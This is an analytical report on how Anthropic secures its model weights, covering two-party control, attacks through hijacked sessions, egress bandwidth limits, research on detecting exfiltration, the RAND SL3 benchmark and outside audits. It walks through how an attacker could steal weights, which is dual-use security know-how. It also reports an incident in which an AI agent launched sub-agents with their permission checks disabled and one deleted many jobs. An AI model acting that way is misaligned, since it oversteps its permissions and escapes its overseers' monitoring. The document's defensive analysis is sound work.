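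The attacker could also target the researcher's own laptop by sending a second email with malware attached. Allowlisting and EDR should block the malware unless it is fairly sophisticated. If they fail, the attacker has access to an approved device on an approved network. Segmentation should then limit which systems the laptop can reach, while central monitoring checks for unusual activity.

The attacker must still get through two-party control to read the weights. Malware can't physically use a security key, but it might display a false prompt that gets the researcher to use the key. The attacker could then submit a believable reason for access, perhaps copied from one of the researcher's earlier requests. The second person has to recognise that the request is false. The attacker faces the limits on outbound data only if the second person approves the request.

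The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an Anthropic API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. They used models outside their assigned work, including the powerful Mythos Preview, which was exposed for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip in April 2026 and closed it off within 90 minutes. ai.rud.is reported that the contractors did not get any weights. An API key lets its holder use the model on Anthropic's servers, so the incident didn't test the controls on copying the weights.

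### If the approver is careless

An attacker with the phished password but not the hardware key can't submit a request, so an approver who agrees to everything doesn't help them. Such an approver makes a difference once the attacker has taken over the researcher's laptop, because two-party control then amounts to one employee's authentication, a time limit and a record of the request. The record may help investigators afterwards, but the attacker could already have stolen the weights.

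Approvers have good reason to become careless. Someone who handles ten requests a week sees about 500 a year, and in most years all of them will be made in good faith. The approver learns that approving requests is correct and that asking questions annoys colleagues.

Reviewers who rarely see a malicious request may approve one by mistake. Anthropic has seen this in its employees' use of Claude Code, a programming tool in which Claude writes and runs commands. Employees usually have to approve any command that isn't on their list of permitted ones. In February 2026 Anthropic judged this review weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant, and thought the likely reason was that almost none of the commands people reviewed were malicious. Requests for model weights are rarer and more obviously serious, so approvers probably take more care with them. But they too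 rarely see a malicious request, and Anthropic hasn't published any test of how often they reject a false one.

A careful approver could expose a request that the researcher never knowingly made by calling the researcher or asking in person. Checking the stated reason against the researcher's current work would also help, although an attacker who has been reading the researcher's messages could invent a reason that fits.

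### If the attacker controls an approved session

In a worse case, the researcher has a real need for the weights and gets proper approval. The attacker, who already controls the laptop, waits for access to begin and then uses malware to read the files through the researcher's session.

Most of the earlier controls are now useless, because the researcher has satisfied them for the attacker. The requests come from an approved device and network location, and the researcher used a real hardware key. The researcher also gave the second person a real reason for access, so even a perfect approver would have said yes. Hourly authentication helps only a little if the researcher keeps working and uses the key again each time.

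This also shows why it is misleading to multiply the strengths of separate controls. Suppose that the hardware key, device check, network check and second approver each stop nine attacks in ten. If they failed independently, an attack would get past all four only once in 10,000 attempts:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

But an attacker who hijacks an approved session gets past all four controls at once. If one in ten attempts to infect the right laptop at the right time succeeds, the attacker has a one in ten chance of getting past all four. These numbers are invented, but the controls do depend on each other.

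The attacker still has only the permissions that the researcher received, and only until the approval expires. EDR may detect the malware, and central monitoring may detect that the researcher is reading far more data than usual. Anthropic's technical controls also prevent anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter, so the attacker can't simply copy them into a private account. The limits on outbound data matter most here because they apply even when the person requesting the files looks legitimate.

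Anthropic can also reduce the number of such sessions. Its October 2024 plan included research tools that work without direct access to the weights. If researchers can run experiments on a model through an interface, fewer of them will need an approved session, and there will be fewer laptops that an attacker could infect to reach the weights.

### What Anthropic still had to fix

In May 2025 Anthropic listed five areas for further work. It wanted to:

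- resolve and reduce exceptions to its controls and bypasses around them
- keep better track of whether it was resolving exceptions on time
- find and treat new risks faster
- automate more of its safeguards and the checks that staff comply with them
- bring in outside experts more often

The first item is probably the most important for judging the other controls, because one badly placed exception could matter more than dozens of working controls. An exception might let a team run software that isn't on the approved list, and a bypass might let an engineer skip the usual approval during an emergency. Companies often need such arrangements, but an attacker can use them too. Anthropic did not say how many it had or whether any applied to the weights.

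In an incident from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, outdated instructions led an AI agent to bypass permission checks. As ai.rud.is described it, an employee gave the agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover the employee's AI use, and the company learned of the incident only because of the deletions. It thought the agent had made a mistake but had no monitoring record to confirm this. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass. There is no sign that anyone tried to take weights, but an intruder with access to the same unmonitored tools might have caused less visible damage and stayed hidden for longer.

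Anthropic's descriptions are also selective. In its report on Opus 4, it explained four of more than 100 new controls in some detail and summarised others in a few words each. Withholding some details is sensible because a full description would also help attackers. But outsiders can learn little about the controls' strength from their number, and they can't tell whether Anthropic left out minor measures or important weaknesses.

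Later reports have the same problem. In February 2026 Anthropic listed ten notable controls for model weights and removed some of the text attached to two-party control for public safety reasons. It listed ten again in August, and ai.rud.is found that Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Anthropic therefore knows of limitations in most of these controls that the public can't assess.

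Anthropic later said that it began the April 2026 hardening programme because its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its models had become more attractive to well-resourced attackers, its staff were using many more autonomous agents, and it was adding infrastructure quickly. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and by early summer most teams had met its criteria for returning to their previous jobs.

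In its safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aimed to achieve "a strong majority" of a longer list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. It reasoned that security depends on the weakest link, so it has to get many small things right. In October 2026 it added goals for platform security and the physical security of data centres, because it was building more of its own data centres.

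## Limits on how fast data can leave

An intruder who gets past two-party control can read the weights but still has to copy them to a computer outside Anthropic's control. Anthropic slows the copying with egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave the computing environment where it keeps the weights. Anthropic described many of its ASL-3 controls as best practice at other security-conscious organisations, but called this one experimental.

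Most secrets are too small for an upload limit to protect. Even at one megabit per second, a 20-character password leaves in under a thousandth of a second. Model weights can fill terabytes (TB, trillions of bytes), so copying them takes time and shows up in records of network traffic. RAND observed in 2024 that large models are easier to monitor for this reason. Ryan Greenblatt made a similar argument in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), contrasting weights with source code and dissidents' emails.

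The limit works even if the defender doesn't know how the attacker got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes (GB) leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB. Two of the paper's five authors work at Anthropic.

This guarantee holds only if the attacker can't raise the limit. Anthropic hoped that its controls would eventually work even against someone who had already compromised much of its network, but it did not publish what enforces the limits or who can change them. If an ordinary administrator can change them, an attacker who takes over that administrator's account can too.

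### How long a theft takes

The time a thief needs depends on two numbers:

transfer time = file size ÷ permitted rate

Engineers measure network speeds in bits per second and file sizes in bytes. A byte is eight bits, so a 1 TB file contains 8 trillion bits. Copying it at one gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. The table uses 1 TB as an illustration because Anthropic has not published the size of Opus 4.

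| Permitted rate | Time to copy 1 TB |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

To prevent a theft, the transfer time must be longer than the time Anthropic needs to notice the transfer and stop it. If that takes 24 hours in all, the permitted rate has to be below:

8 trillion bits ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 93 megabits per second

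If the weights can only be copied out slowly enough, someone can cut the connection while the thief has only part of the file, which probably won't run as a model.

Noticing an attack can take far longer than stopping it. The Next Web reported that the contractors who misused Anthropic's models had access for several weeks, but that the company took 90 minutes to cut them off once it knew. If a theft of weights went unnoticed for two weeks, the limit would have to be below about 6.6 megabits per second to keep a full 1 TB file from leaving. Anthropic would probably notice a theft of weights sooner, because a terabyte leaving a research system is unusual in itself.

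Anthropic has not published the permitted rate either. The best public clue to the size of the weights is a comment on *text compression can help secure model weights*, which quotes Anthropic's February 2026 risk report as discussing "multi-terabyte model weights". That report came nine months after Opus 4, so the phrase may describe larger models. Transferring a 3 TB file would take under seven hours at one gigabit per second and about nine months at one megabit per second, and outsiders can't tell which rate is closer to Anthropic's limit. Anthropic has a good reason to keep the rate secret, since a thief who knew it could plan around it.

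### Why one limit for the whole company fails

A single limit on everything that leaves the company would be simple, but it doesn't suit a company that sells access to its models. Suppose a service sends its customers a trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes per token:

1 trillion × 4 bytes = 4 TB a day

This averages about 370 megabits per second, and the limit must be at least that high or customers won't get their answers. A thief who could use all of that capacity would copy 1 TB in six hours.

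Actual volumes may be in this range. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), a post about the paper by Rinberg and Carrell's group, estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day. The commenter who quoted Anthropic's risk report suggested 1 to 10 TB per data centre per day, and the same range for the weights of a frontier model. These are rough guesses. Someone replying in the discussion of Greenblatt's post also thought it reasonably likely that a company's normal outflow is similar in size to its best model's weights. The method depends on this, because if normal traffic were a thousand times larger than the weights, any limit that customers would tolerate would not slow a thief much.

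A thief can't take the whole allowance unnoticed, because customers would stop getting answers and complain. To avoid notice, the thief can use only the gap between normal traffic and the limit. If the limit in the example were set at 500 megabits per second to leave room for busy periods, the gap would average about 130 megabits per second, and taking 1 TB would need about 17 hours. The gap would be wider at quiet times of day.

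Anthropic can do much better by setting limits for particular systems and destinations. A research storage system has no customers, so it needs to send very little to the internet. A server that answers customers needs to send only as much text as it can produce. If a thousand servers share the 4 TB equally, each sends 4 GB a day. At that rate, a thief controlling one server would need 250 days to copy 1 TB.

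The destination of a transfer matters because some of the largest legitimate transfers are copies of the weights. To release a model, a company has to copy the weights to every data centre that will run it, and such a transfer looks like a theft if judged by volume alone. Anthropic could distinguish the two by allowing large transfers only between named sites.

Anthropic did not say how it divided up its limits in May 2025, but it did say that introducing them forced it to work out how data was leaving its internal systems, and that this improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. That improvement may have been the most dependable benefit of the first version, because it doesn't require a low limit. Staff who know what normally leaves a system, and where it goes, have a better chance of spotting an unusual transfer at any speed.

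### Weaknesses of a bandwidth limit

A thief may steal a smaller copy of the weights than the defender planned for, because developers often store a copy with fewer bits per number so that the model costs less to run. A copy half the size takes half as long to steal, so the 9.3 days in the table become about 4.6. A developer should therefore base its limits on the smallest copy that is still dangerous.

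An attacker might also use several channels at once. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 10,000 servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights, so quickly that nobody has time to intervene. In the earlier example, a thief who controlled all thousand servers could again send out 4 TB a day. The defender therefore needs a limit on the total as well as on each system, and monitoring that adds up many small flows.

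Exempted traffic is another weakness. Backups and transfers between data centres may need more capacity than a strict limit allows, and data could leave faster through any route exempted for them. Anthropic was still reducing exceptions to its controls in general when it released Opus 4. A network limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a storage drive, so office and data-centre security have to guard against that.

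A very slow theft may succeed if nobody notices it. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues point out that a model stolen over months or years may have lost its value by the time the thief has all of it. This argument is good for a business rival, who wants the current state of the art. It is weaker for the danger behind ASL-3, because a model that could help an amateur make a weapon in 2025 could still do so in 2027. Against that danger, slowing the transfer to 93 days helps mainly by giving Anthropic more time to find the thief.

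### Checking and shrinking the traffic

Any limit on how fast data can leave the servers that produce customers' answers must be high enough to let those answers through. Researchers have tried to get around this by checking the answers for hidden data or by making them smaller.

*Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (2024) proposes having a separate language model score how predictable each outgoing message is. Ordinary prose is fairly predictable, unlike the numbers in a weights file. The company would let predictable messages through and cap the total volume of everything else. By the paper's estimate, stealing a 2 TB model would take 2,000 days with a cap of 1 GB a day, although compression could shorten this. With a cap of 100 MB a day, it would take 20,000 days. The filter could wrongly flag many messages without harming customers, because those messages would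 still go out unless the cap had been reached.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues doubted that this would be enough, because a capable attacker could make stolen data read like normal text. They proposed checking whether the model really wrote each answer:

1. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and then picks one using a random number. The server generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed.
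2. A separate, trusted server with the same model and the same seed repeats the calculation.
3. The trusted server compares the tokens in the answer with the ones the model should have picked. Some differences are innocent, because computers round numbers slightly differently, so the researchers measured how much variation to expect.
4. Larger differences suggest that someone has altered the answer, or that the system has a bug.

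The researchers tested this on openly published models with 3 to 30 billion parameters (individual weights). On one of the largest, they estimated that an attacker trying to avoid detection could take less than 0.5 per cent of the data they otherwise could, which would slow the theft by a factor of at least 200. With about 1 TB of traffic a day, stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper gives the traffic as 1,000 gigabits, but the calculation gives this result only with gigabytes.

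The paper is also inconsistent about false alarms. The abstract gives a rate below 1 per cent, while the introduction gives 0.01 per cent. At 1 per cent, a busy service would have a hundred times as many false alarms to investigate as at 0.01 per cent. The method also adds a security risk, because the trusted server needs its own copy of the weights, which the company has to protect too.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues tried compressing the answers. Text compresses much better than weights do, so if a secure system sent compressed answers to a less sensitive machine, which expanded them for customers, the secure system's data limit could be stricter. Using small language models adapted to particular topics, the researchers compressed chatbot conversations to about 9 per cent of their size, measured in tokens, compared with 18 per cent without the adaptation. Compression to a tenth would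 reduce the 4 TB a day in the example to 400 GB, and a thief using all of that capacity would need two and a half days to take 1 TB instead of six hours. This advantage would shrink if someone found a good way to compress weights, which other researchers are working on.

The same paper explores a much stricter arrangement, in which the most capable model never sends any text. A weaker model outside the secure system drafts an answer and asks yes/no questions about it, and the stronger model answers each with a single bit. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the weaker model and Claude Opus 4.5 as the stronger one, ten of these one-bit answers closed 23 to 72 per cent of the performance gap between the two on easier benchmarks and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones.

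Those figures overstate what the ten bits contributed. When Haiku answered its own questions, it did almost as well in several tests. On school-level maths problems, it recovered 19 per cent of the answers that only the larger models had got right, compared with 23 per cent with Opus's help. On a set of competition maths problems, it did better without Opus. Opus also had the correct solution available when it replied, which it wouldn't have for a real customer's question. The ordinary compression results look much closer to practical use.

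### From preliminary limits to isolated networks

When Anthropic released Opus 4, it had "preliminary" egress controls and monitoring that could block suspicious outbound traffic. Anthropic expected its limits on outbound data to make it very difficult, "over time", to copy out the weights before anyone noticed, but it did not claim that the limits were already low enough to stop a theft. It did not disclose how far the protection at release fell short of that goal.

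Anthropic also thought that it might eventually have to keep weights on airgapped networks, which have no connection to outside networks, and that egress controls would help it prepare. The companies and security specialists working on SL5, RAND's highest security level, have drafted a design for such a network. The draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes an isolated network for developing, training and internally using models. The network keeps the weights in "Weight Enclaves", each of which is within a single building and runs only approved code.

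In this design, each enclave still has a physical limit on outbound data, which is meant to hold even if other security measures fail. Anything too large for that limit must travel on encrypted storage devices. This makes ordinary work much harder. Training one model across several sites might become impossible, or might require staff to carry data between buildings every day. The design covers development and internal use, so the draft leaves open how a company would serve the public from such a network. Customers would need some connection to it, and the company would still have to limit and check what left through that connection.

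Anthropic began exploring isolated networks in 2026 as one of its "moonshot" security projects. *Previous goals*, an archive of its safety roadmap, shows that in February the company was considering a small mock-up of its research environment, with isolated networks and a few permitted remote connections, to find out how much productivity it would lose. It was also considering a system in which all staff, including researchers, would use models through an interface and never handle the raw weights.

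By April, Anthropic had chosen the mock-up and planned to finish an inventory of the necessary components by 15 May. On 5 May it postponed the deadline to 30 September to put the resources into general hardening. Anthropic had earlier described egress controls as a step towards isolated networks, but it had become "skeptical" that such networks would be feasible within the next one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

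Anthropic was more optimistic by the autumn. In a 19 October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it reported that it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. It had done much less on the physical security such a network would need. It planned to deploy inference systems, which run finished models, in isolated environments "in the near future", but did not say which models they would run or whether they would serve customers.

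Anthropic's second moonshot project resembles the work of Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic. The company built a prototype that checks whether the outputs of its live service come from a particular set of weights. It also began attaching cryptographic signatures to all its internal token traffic, which exposed one rare and harmless fault. Anthropic presented the project as a defence against attackers who tamper with a model, but a similar check might reveal stolen data in a model's answers. In the October update, Anthropic gives no figure for outbound bandwidth and does not say whether the limits have become stricter since May 2025.

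## How the controls compare with outside benchmarks and who has checked them

RAND's benchmark for SL3, the level meant to protect against criminal syndicates and insiders, is the most detailed public list to compare with Anthropic's controls. SL3 is the RAND level closest to ASL-3, although ASL-3 doesn't cover the insiders with the most access. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an essay on companies' safety claims, argues that SL3 is the right level for current models because criminals who stole the weights might publish them or pass them on. It also argues that real assurance would require SL5, but that even a safety-focused company shouldn't build SL5 alone while less careful rivals rush ahead.

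RAND's experts largely agreed on the lists for SL1 and SL2. For SL3, some wanted a slightly stricter list, some wanted a slightly looser one, and others wanted to add or remove a few measures. RAND meant the benchmark to reveal companies that consistently fall short, so missing one measure proves little, but missing several in the same area is a warning sign.

### The SL3 benchmark item by item

The table covers twelve of the main items. "Met" means only that Anthropic says it has a measure of that kind. "Not disclosed" means Anthropic hasn't said whether it has one, so the measure may still exist. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's May 2025 report on Opus 4, with some from its October 2024 plan and its February 2026 *Risk Report*.

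| SL3 measure | What Anthropic has published | On Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised, restricted storage of weights | Restricted storage locations; by 2026, technical blocks on writing weights elsewhere | Met |
| Dedicated devices for weights and the data that secures them | Nothing specific | Not disclosed |
| Access to weights only through an interface that resists copying | A plan for such research tools in October 2024 | Not disclosed |
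| Strict access control, including approval by more than one person | Two-party control | Met |
| Automated and manual monitoring, with frequent checks for signs of a break-in | Central logging, automated alerts and intrusion detection; manual monitoring planned in October 2024 | Partly met |
| Sweeps of the premises for intruders and hidden devices | Layered office security; sweeps planned in October 2024 | Partly met |
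| Compliance with NIST SP 800-171, a US government security standard, or an equivalent | Controls that draw on a related standard, NIST 800-53 | Partly met |
| Insider threat programme | Controls against basic insiders; a structured programme planned in October 2024 | Partly met |
| Ongoing penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) | Regular outside penetration tests and a bug bounty | Met |
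| Advanced red-teaming by an elite outside team that sees the design and code and also plays the insider | Simulated attacks by outside experts, with no details of their access | Partly met |
| Effective honeypots | Honeypots | Met |
| Two independent layers of security | Many layers, with no evidence on whether they are independent | Partly met |

Anthropic has published least about staff access to the weights. RAND considers it critical to let fewer people reach the weights and to harden the interfaces they use, because both measures reduce the risk from insiders and from outsiders who pose as them. Some of its experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

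Anthropic has not published how many people can request access to the weights. Two-party control works the same way with 20 people as with 500, but with 500 an attacker has 25 times as many laptops to try to compromise.

Anthropic had probably not fully met the SL3 item on interfaces when it released Opus 4, because in February 2026 it was still only considering a research project to keep all its staff away from the raw weights. RAND's requirement is somewhat looser than that, since the interface need only reduce the risk of copying. Anthropic's limits on where anyone can write the weights partly meet this requirement.

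Some of Anthropic's controls can fail together, which also makes the requirement for two independent layers harder to meet. An attacker who hijacks a session gets past the hardware key, the device check and the second approver at once, so those three count as roughly one layer against that attack. The egress bandwidth controls are the best candidate for a second layer, but they were still preliminary in May 2025.

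Anthropic went further than SL3 in a few places. RAND waits until SL4 to ask for strict lists of approved programs, the third level of the SLSA framework for verified builds, and hardware-enforced limits on output rate. Anthropic had some version of all three in May 2025, although it did not say which SLSA level it had reached or whether hardware enforced its limits. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about limiting output rate. Some called it an incredibly useful tool that would barely affect legitimate work, and others thought it ineffective and very disruptive.

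These extra controls don't make up for the gaps. RAND warned that spending more on defending against one category of attack does not compensate for weakness against another, and it generally advised companies to get one security level working well before investing in the next.

### How many people work on security

In the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic expected to need roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees on security and security-adjacent work. When it released Opus 4, the figure was 5.2 per cent, and Anthropic considered the commitment fulfilled.

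Anthropic's security staff made up 5.2 per cent of the company, just inside the range, which starts at 5 per cent. In a company of 1,000 people, that is 52 people, two more than the minimum. If that company then hired 100 people for sales and research, the same 52 would make up 4.7 per cent, below the range. A year earlier, Anthropic had put the share working on security-adjacent areas at around 8 per cent. The two figures may not count the same jobs, and the security team could have grown while its share of a fast-growing company shrank.

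"Security-adjacent" is also a loose term, and Anthropic gave no breakdown. RAND sets no percentage for SL3. It asks for more capacity than at SL2, concrete experience with advanced persistent threats, and staff who have worked on security at leading organisations. Anthropic's October 2024 plan included an in-house team with that sort of background. Details of the team's experience would be more informative than the percentage and would give an attacker little help.

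### What the certificates test

Anthropic listed four attestations and certifications in its report on Opus 4:

- SOC 2 Type 2, in which an accounting firm examines whether a company's security controls worked as described over a period of months
- ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, under which a company assesses its risks, chooses controls and reviews them regularly
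- ISO 42001, a similar standard for managing AI systems
- CSA STAR Level 2, an outside assessment of cloud security under a scheme run by an industry body, the Cloud Security Alliance

Each requires an outside auditor, which makes them better evidence than a company's own statement. An auditor can catch a company that writes a good policy and then ignores it. But the audits show much less about whether a skilled gang could steal the weights, because the auditor mostly checks the company's records against controls the company chose.

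Suppose, for example, that employees make 500 requests for access in a year under two-party control, and an auditor checks a random sample of 25 for a second person's approval. If one request bypassed the rule, the auditor has a 5 per cent chance of picking it. If ten did, the chance of finding at least one is about 40 per cent. A request that an attacker submitted and a careless colleague approved would pass the check, because a second person did approve it.

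SOC 2 compliance is weak evidence that Anthropic met ASL-3 in particular. Anthropic had already named it as an example of outside validation in its ASL-2 standard, so it can't show that the company had moved up to ASL-3. ISO 42001 covers how a company governs its AI systems in general, and preventing theft is a small part of that. Anthropic also did not say which of its systems each audit covered, and an audit of a customer-facing product might provide little evidence about the research systems that hold weights.

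For SL3, RAND instead chose NIST SP 800-171, which sets out how US government contractors must protect sensitive unclassified information. RAND expected companies to adopt the top level of CMMC, the Defense Department's certification for its contractors, later on. Anthropic mentioned neither in May 2025. It said its programme incorporates standards from NIST 800-53, the larger catalogue from which 800-171 derives, but a company can incorporate some of that catalogue without meeting all of 800-171.

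### The audits of the ASL-3 design

The most relevant evidence is Anthropic's one-sentence statement that outside auditors had examined its initial design for the ASL-3 controls and made "important suggestions" for improving it. Anthropic did not name the auditors, publish their findings, or say how many of the suggestions it had adopted by the time it released Opus 4.

An audit of a design also can't show whether the controls work. An auditor could approve the plan for two-party control without learning whether any team is permanently exempt from it. To find that out, someone has to examine the system in operation or try to break into it. Anthropic hires penetration testers and red teamers to look for weaknesses that could expose the weights, but it has published none of their results.

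Anthropic asked rather little of itself here. The ASL-3 standard required it to "develop plans" for audits and to share the findings with management. It expected those plans to include three things:

- independent validation of its threat modelling and risk assessment
- an audit, based on samples, of whether the controls work in practice
- periodic, broad tests by red-teamers well known in the industry and recognised in competitions

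This programme is sensible. But the company could meet the criterion on release day with the plans alone, and nobody outside management had to see the auditors' findings.

Anthropic also decided for itself whether it had met the standard as a whole. It could change the standard's wording, and eight days before the release it narrowed the range of insiders the standard covered. That change led some critics to suspect that Anthropic had not been complying with the earlier version.

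### Themes or commitments

Anthropic's first RSP, from September 2023, listed fairly concrete ASL-3 measures. Staff would use the weights through managed interfaces rather than download them directly. Anthropic would limit queries from each set of credentials, and an internal red team would have ongoing access to designs and code. Anthropic also promised a fuller list once RAND had published its study.

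In the October 2024 rewrite, Anthropic replaced this with broad criteria. For example, it would build "strong perimeters and access controls", which it expected to include some combination of encryption, cloud security, access management and other measures. An AI safety researcher who compared the two texts, but had not audited Anthropic's security, objected that the new one named themes and committed Anthropic to very little that anyone could check. The researcher added that the fuller list had never appeared, although RAND's study had come out in May.

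The wording confirms the objection. One of the measures Anthropic expected to use was "weight access minimization". A company could claim to have done that if 30 people can reach the weights, or even 300 if it used to be 600. A commitment to a maximum of, say, 50 people would be checkable.

Anthropic had a good reason to avoid fixed lists, since nobody knew in advance which measures would work best. With the October 2024 rewrite, it published 17 planned security controls, which it described as non-binding. Many of them appeared in its May 2025 report, including hardware keys, honeypots and lists of approved programs. But none of the 17 was a limit on outbound data, the control that Anthropic presented first in that report. A binding list from October 2024 would have left out this limit and might have kept the engineers who built it busy with other controls.

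The researcher who raised the objection later withdrew it, concluding that a promise to install particular measures could waste resources. Another reader pointed out that the new text was more precise than the old about which attackers Anthropic had to stop and how it should validate its defences. Specifying the attackers is more important in a security standard than specifying the tools.

Anthropic said in October 2024 that it had kept its description of the controls general to protect sensitive details. That only partly justifies the vagueness. Publishing the permitted rate of outbound data or the location of the decoys would be foolish, but the number of people who can request access, the number of overdue exceptions and the names of the auditors would be of little use to a thief. An auditor under a confidentiality agreement could also review the sensitive details and publish only a verdict.

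The case for flexibility therefore depends on outside auditing, as the researcher who withdrew the objection noted. If a company can choose its own measures, someone else has to judge whether they provide the promised protection. Anthropic kept the flexibility but did not assign anyone outside the company to make that judgment.

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had found the specific lists of required controls in its earlier policies "overly rigid", and it kept the ASL-3 label with a general description of the protection. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections or replace them with measures at least as robust. Outsiders cannot compare the robustness of two sets of controls when the company redacts the caveats on them.

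### What raters and reviewers have examined

No outside security assessor has published a judgment on how well these controls protect the weights of Opus 4. Several organisations have rated or reviewed Anthropic, but they assessed other things.

The best-known rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Anthropic came first of nine companies with a score of 2.66, ahead of OpenAI at 2.28 and Google DeepMind at 2.01, and that no company earned better than a C+. eWeek cautioned that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

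In an earlier edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic almost the same score, 2.64. It graded companies in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. None of these is devoted to weight security, so a company could score well on the index and protect its weights poorly against theft, or the reverse.

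SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk, was less favourable. In 2025 TIME reported that SaferAI had lowered Anthropic's score since its previous survey in October, partly because of changes the company had made. SaferAI too rated the company's approach to managing risk and did not test its defences.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from AI models automating research to be very low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report with access to some unpublished material. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, and criticised the rigour of the analysis on several points. The review did not cover the appendix on weight security.

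According to ai.rud.is, a METR employee spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal use of AI models, and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. A similar test of the controls on the weights would be much better evidence that they work than a certificate.

Of the published verdicts on the weights controls, the ai.rud.is post comes closest to a security professional's. Its author reads Anthropic's August 2026 risk report from a security point of view and praises the company for openly excluding theft by states, but finds the accounts of incidents more useful than the risk ratings. The author worked from the published text and had no access to Anthropic's systems.

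Anthropic's claims in its risk reports are modest. In February 2026 it wrote that its programme "attempts to implement" defence in depth and that it had tried to align broadly with SOC 2 and the ISO standards. The appendix lists controls but gives no test results, such as how far a red team got or how long it took someone to notice it.

Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from its management, has had the power to request a wider outside review of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers. When The Next Web covered the August report, the trust had not requested a review.

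### What credible outside checking would involve

In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that a working regime needs an overseer with authority and expertise, security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a way to enforce it. When any of these was weak, more companies failed to comply.

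In May 2025 Anthropic had written requirements and some private verification. It had no outside overseer for its weights security, and no one could penalise it for falling short of its own standard, except customers, investors or employees who lost confidence in it. Mitch and colleagues would class this as self-regulation, which they compared with three stricter approaches:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on companies |
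|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | High | High | High |
| Government approval for companies that sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with voluntary government help | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements about regimes that mostly don't exist yet. They concern what outsiders can rely on across a whole industry, and a careful company may do far better than the average under self-regulation. Mitch and colleagues also warned that the strictest approach, with its heavy requirements, could slow innovation and shut out small companies. They thought the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous one expects AI to become.

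Under the strictest approach, a company would register its model and submit a security plan to a government body, which would review the plan and inspect the company in person. Government testers would try to break in, employees could report problems with legal protection, and the company would file quarterly risk reports. If the company failed, the regulator could demand corrections, impose rising penalties, publish the failure or suspend operations. Anthropic expanded its internal channel for reporting breaches of the RSP in early 2026, but those complaints go to the company itself.

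Much of this could happen without a new law. Anthropic could let an assessor it does not control compare its systems with the SL3 benchmark and publish the result for each item, with sensitive details removed. The assessor would need to see the list of exceptions. The red team should start its attacks from an employee's laptop as well as from the internet, and should include someone playing an insider.

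The outbound limits would be fairly easy to test. RAND includes trial thefts of weights in its SL4 benchmark, and a company could run one with a worthless file as large as the real weights. Testers would try to copy the file out and measure what fraction of it had left when security staff cut them off. Anthropic could publish that fraction without revealing the permitted rate.

In its 2026 policy, Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which AI developers must make a case for their safety and whether that case is good enough. It adds that auditors and standards bodies could do some of this voluntarily in the meantime.

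## The exclusion of insiders with access to the weights

On 14 May, eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed which of its own employees the ASL-3 Security Standard covered. The standard lists "internal employees" among the attackers in scope, but a footnote excludes some of them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect on 31 March, excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. The revised footnote excluded insiders who met either condition.

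| | Version 2.1 (31 March 2025) | Version 2.2 (14 May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic promised to mitigate | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
| Whom it excluded | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| How it defined these groups | No definitions | Basic and sophisticated insiders defined by access |
| When it would improve the protections | While preparing for ASL-4 | While preparing for "higher security levels" |

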